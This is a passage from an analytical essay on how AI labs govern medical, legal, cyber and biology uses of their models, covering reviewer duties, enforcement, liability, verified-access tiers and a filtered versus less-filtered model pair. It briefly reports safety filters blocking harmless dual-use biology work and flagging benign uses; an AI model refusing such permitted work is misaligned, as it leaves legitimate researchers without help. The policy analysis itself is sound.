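The start-up has the same problem on a smaller scale. With 10,000 users a week, it would need 500 hours of review a week, which would cost $75,000 at the invented rate of $150 an hour used earlier. The cost of one week's review would also pay clinicians to check 3,000 test replies. As with the medical scribes, that check could support a claim that serious errors occur in fewer than 0.1% of replies.

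Under Anthropic's policy, doing this doesn't exempt the start-up from having someone review every reply, however good its test results are. The policy also doesn't require a company with a reviewer to have any test results. The rule replaces domain-specific assurance with a human check, and neither lab requires the company to measure how many errors the reviewer misses. A limit on measured errors would suit a large product much better, because the cost of testing doesn't rise with every new user. A lab could apply such a limit to its own assistant as well as to its customers' products.

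The exclusions also encourage some odd designs. The start-up can avoid the duty to review by listing the common causes of chest tightness without asking about the woman's age or heart disease. Doctors would usually want that information, and a checker may be less safe without it.

The start-up also competes with the lab's assistant, which gives the same advice immediately and without the cost of a reviewer. This advantage can discourage start-ups from entering the market even if neither lab intended it, much as regulatory costs seem to have hurt Woebot.

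### Enforcement

Anthropic monitors its services for violations and can warn a customer, limit its use or close its account. OpenAI can also cut off access, and it lets customers appeal. Neither company's policy gives examples of a customer that lost access for offering medical or legal advice without a reviewer, though companies seldom include individual cases in such policies. Anthropic's estimate of its revenue from customers who broke its rules is also little help in judging how the reviewer requirement is enforced, because it includes breaches of commercial terms.

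The duty to review would be hard to enforce through monitoring alone. A lab can see that its model wrote "go to the emergency department now", but it usually can't see whether a nurse read the reply before the patient did, because any review happens in the start-up's own software. To check, the lab would have to ask for the reviewers' names and licences, or for a log of what they changed.

Some companies that resell access to the models add requirements that are easier to verify. Databricks, for example, requires customers with outside users to log those users' identities or IP addresses, or make them sign in with two-factor authentication. A log like this helps find someone who misuses the product, but it doesn't show whether its advice was right.

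### Who is best placed to carry the duty?

The labs have a reasonable case for giving deployers this responsibility. A deployer can choose its patients, hire clinicians licensed where those patients live, and find out what happened to the patients afterwards, while the lab often sees little more than a conversation. The right advice about a tight chest could differ between a telephone clinic with a nurse ready to call back within minutes and an app for hikers who may be hours from a hospital. A lab can't write one rule that anticipates every such setting.

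Critics see an attempt to shift liability. Leong told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI intended to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson noted that people could still ask the tools for legal, medical and financial advice, and described the October 2025 revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability for the answers. Bloomberg Government reported that it was still an open question whether the wording would work as a defence in court.

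The critics' argument is strongest when there is no deployer. If OpenAI's reason for the rule is that someone closer to the patient can check the advice, that reason doesn't apply to a person using ChatGPT at home. Under the November 2026 wording, that person no longer risks breaking the rule, but still has no reviewer or any evidence in place of one.

For the start-up, I would not call the rules a mere liability shield.

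A company that sells triage should be responsible for it, but the duties could be divided more fairly. England's NHS standards require a safety case from both the supplier and the practice. The usage policies assign duties only to the customer, who can't inspect the model's training and may not know how often the model misjudges chest pain.

### Access for verified users

Labs check customers much more closely when they fear misuse. Under verified access, a lab checks a customer's identity and purpose, then applies lighter safeguards to that customer. In a report on its filters, Anthropic describes a simple version in which staff manually vet some users before giving them models without those filters. Staff look at whether the user's organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps its information secure.

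Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a more formal system, which has had three tiers since October 2026. It is for security professionals whose legitimate work Claude would otherwise block, such as breaking into a client's network, with the client's permission, to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
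| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

An individual may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and describe their security work. For the Red Team tier, they also need evidence of competence. A small testing firm, for example, must show that it is at least a year old, has two testers with recognised certifications, and has done recent work for a client. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government.

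Anthropic thus checks the qualifications of a penetration tester (someone who attacks systems with permission), but only requires a medical product to have a qualified reviewer. The difference is defensible, because a stolen password or a disabled power grid harms people who never chose to use Claude, and medical products also face device regulators and malpractice claims. Still, Anthropic evidently can verify professional credentials when it considers the danger serious enough.

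Biology has similar programmes. OpenAI's application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires proof of identity, authority to act for an organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. Customers must have controls against misuse by their own staff and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. They may use the access only for approved activities, which can include clinical work and developing diagnostic tests. If a customer's breach of the terms harms a third party, the customer generally has to cover OpenAI's resulting costs.

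These programmes also have a commercial use. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. A lab that can identify those researchers can serve them without loosening the safeguards for everyone.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes combining checks by research institutions with screening of outputs and of users' behaviour over time, an approach borrowed from banks' rules against money laundering. Checking someone's identity once isn't enough, the paper argues, because an approved researcher might gradually drift into misuse, which only monitoring would reveal. But if users are anonymous, the lab may detect misuse without learning who is responsible. Anthropic also combines identity checks with monitoring, and normally keeps verified customers' data so that it can look for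 misuse.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published when the first pair launched in June 2026, described Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic first released Mythos to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, which it ran in collaboration with the US government.

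Fable needs strict filters because anyone can use it. An August update made the filters block fewer biology requests, but they still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch, but warned that the filters would still block some harmless uses because the model's greater hacking skill required a wider safety margin.

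The newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's two verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific research, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. It gives results only for Mythos on two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, so it is unclear how much the safeguards reduce Fable's performance in those fields.

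Mythos and Fable both cost $8 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and $40 per million output tokens. Because Anthropic doesn't charge extra for Mythos's lighter safeguards, it is less likely to be restricting Mythos to create a premium product. The restriction does let Anthropic sell Fable to everyone else.

Governments also influence who gets access. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations after the US government approved.

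### A partial return of the 2020 review

Approval for the Cyber Verification Program normally covers only an organisation's own security work. A company that wants to use the lighter safeguards in products or services it sells needs separate approval for each one. This closely resembles the review OpenAI ran for GPT-3 products.

| | OpenAI's GPT-3 review | Anthropic's review of cybersecurity products |
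|---|---|---|
| Products it covers | Nearly all products before launch | Products that use the lighter cyber safeguards |
| What the developer describes | Its customers, limits on text and plans for reducing risk | The product, its users and how they interact with it |
| Open-ended products | Harder to approve | Not yet eligible |
| Usual time for a decision | Two business days | About one week |
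| Maximum error rate | None | None |

Companies can currently apply to Anthropic to provide two kinds of offering. In a managed service, the company's staff operate Claude and give customers only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a "constrained product", customers use defensive software but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Companies can't yet apply to offer a product that lets customers prompt the model freely.

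The review is aimed at misuse, so a company that accurately describes a tool for checking email attachments for malware could win approval even if the tool wrongly clears one infected file in 50. Staff who review the output of a managed service might catch some of these mistakes, but Anthropic doesn't ask how many they catch. On its biology form, OpenAI likewise asks who wants the model and why, but not how the researchers will find out whether its answers are correct.

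The return of product-by-product review is evidence against the claim that generality makes it impractical to check each use. Anthropic sells a general-purpose model, but it reviewed the uses it considered most dangerous, which were a small part of its business, and left the rest to general rules. A lab could do the same for triage or drug doses. Anthropic's decision to start with hacking and biology is better explained by concern about catastrophic risk than by a general reluctance to inspect customers' products.

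### The labs' products for doctors and lawyers

When a lab sells to professionals, the buyer can supply the qualified reviewer that usage policies require. A lawyer who drafts a contract with Claude can review it before the client sees it, and Anthropic exempts internal drafts and research from the requirement. Professional products can therefore meet the rules at little extra cost, while a company offering a symptom checker to the public needs a clinician it might not otherwise employ.

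Anthropic's website now lists healthcare, legal work, life sciences and financial services among the fields it serves. Anthropic's legal product, Claude for Legal, competes with vendors that pay to use its models. Anthropic presents results for Fable and Mythos 5.2 on 14 tests, including coding, robotics and general office work. None of the tests is devoted to legal research or patient care, so a law firm can't use the results to estimate how often Claude will misstate a case.

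OpenAI's published evidence is stronger in health, where it has HealthBench and comparisons with physicians. Those results show how its models answer set questions, but a hospital would also need to know how often its own doctors accept a wrong answer, particularly late in a shift. A lab can't measure that without the hospital's help.

Anthropic has limited one of its own professional products, Claude Security, to a narrow purpose. The tool is for security teams and runs on Mythos 5.2, although most customers can't use Mythos directly. When it ran on version 5.1, Anthropic made it available to all Enterprise customers. Anthropic asks outside companies that build constrained products to take much the same approach of putting a powerful model inside a product with a limited purpose. This addresses misuse, but a limited purpose would also make it easier to test for mistakes.

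For most other professional uses, the customer has to set the limits. USDM, a consultancy that advises life sciences companies on adopting Claude, tells them to choose the workflow before the model, because comparing quality procedures and drafting marketing material need different kinds of review. It says the customer must define the intended use, test the system as configured, manage changes and keep suitable evidence. This is a fair summary of domain-specific assurance, and USDM makes the customer responsible for all of it. USDM also sells help with this work.
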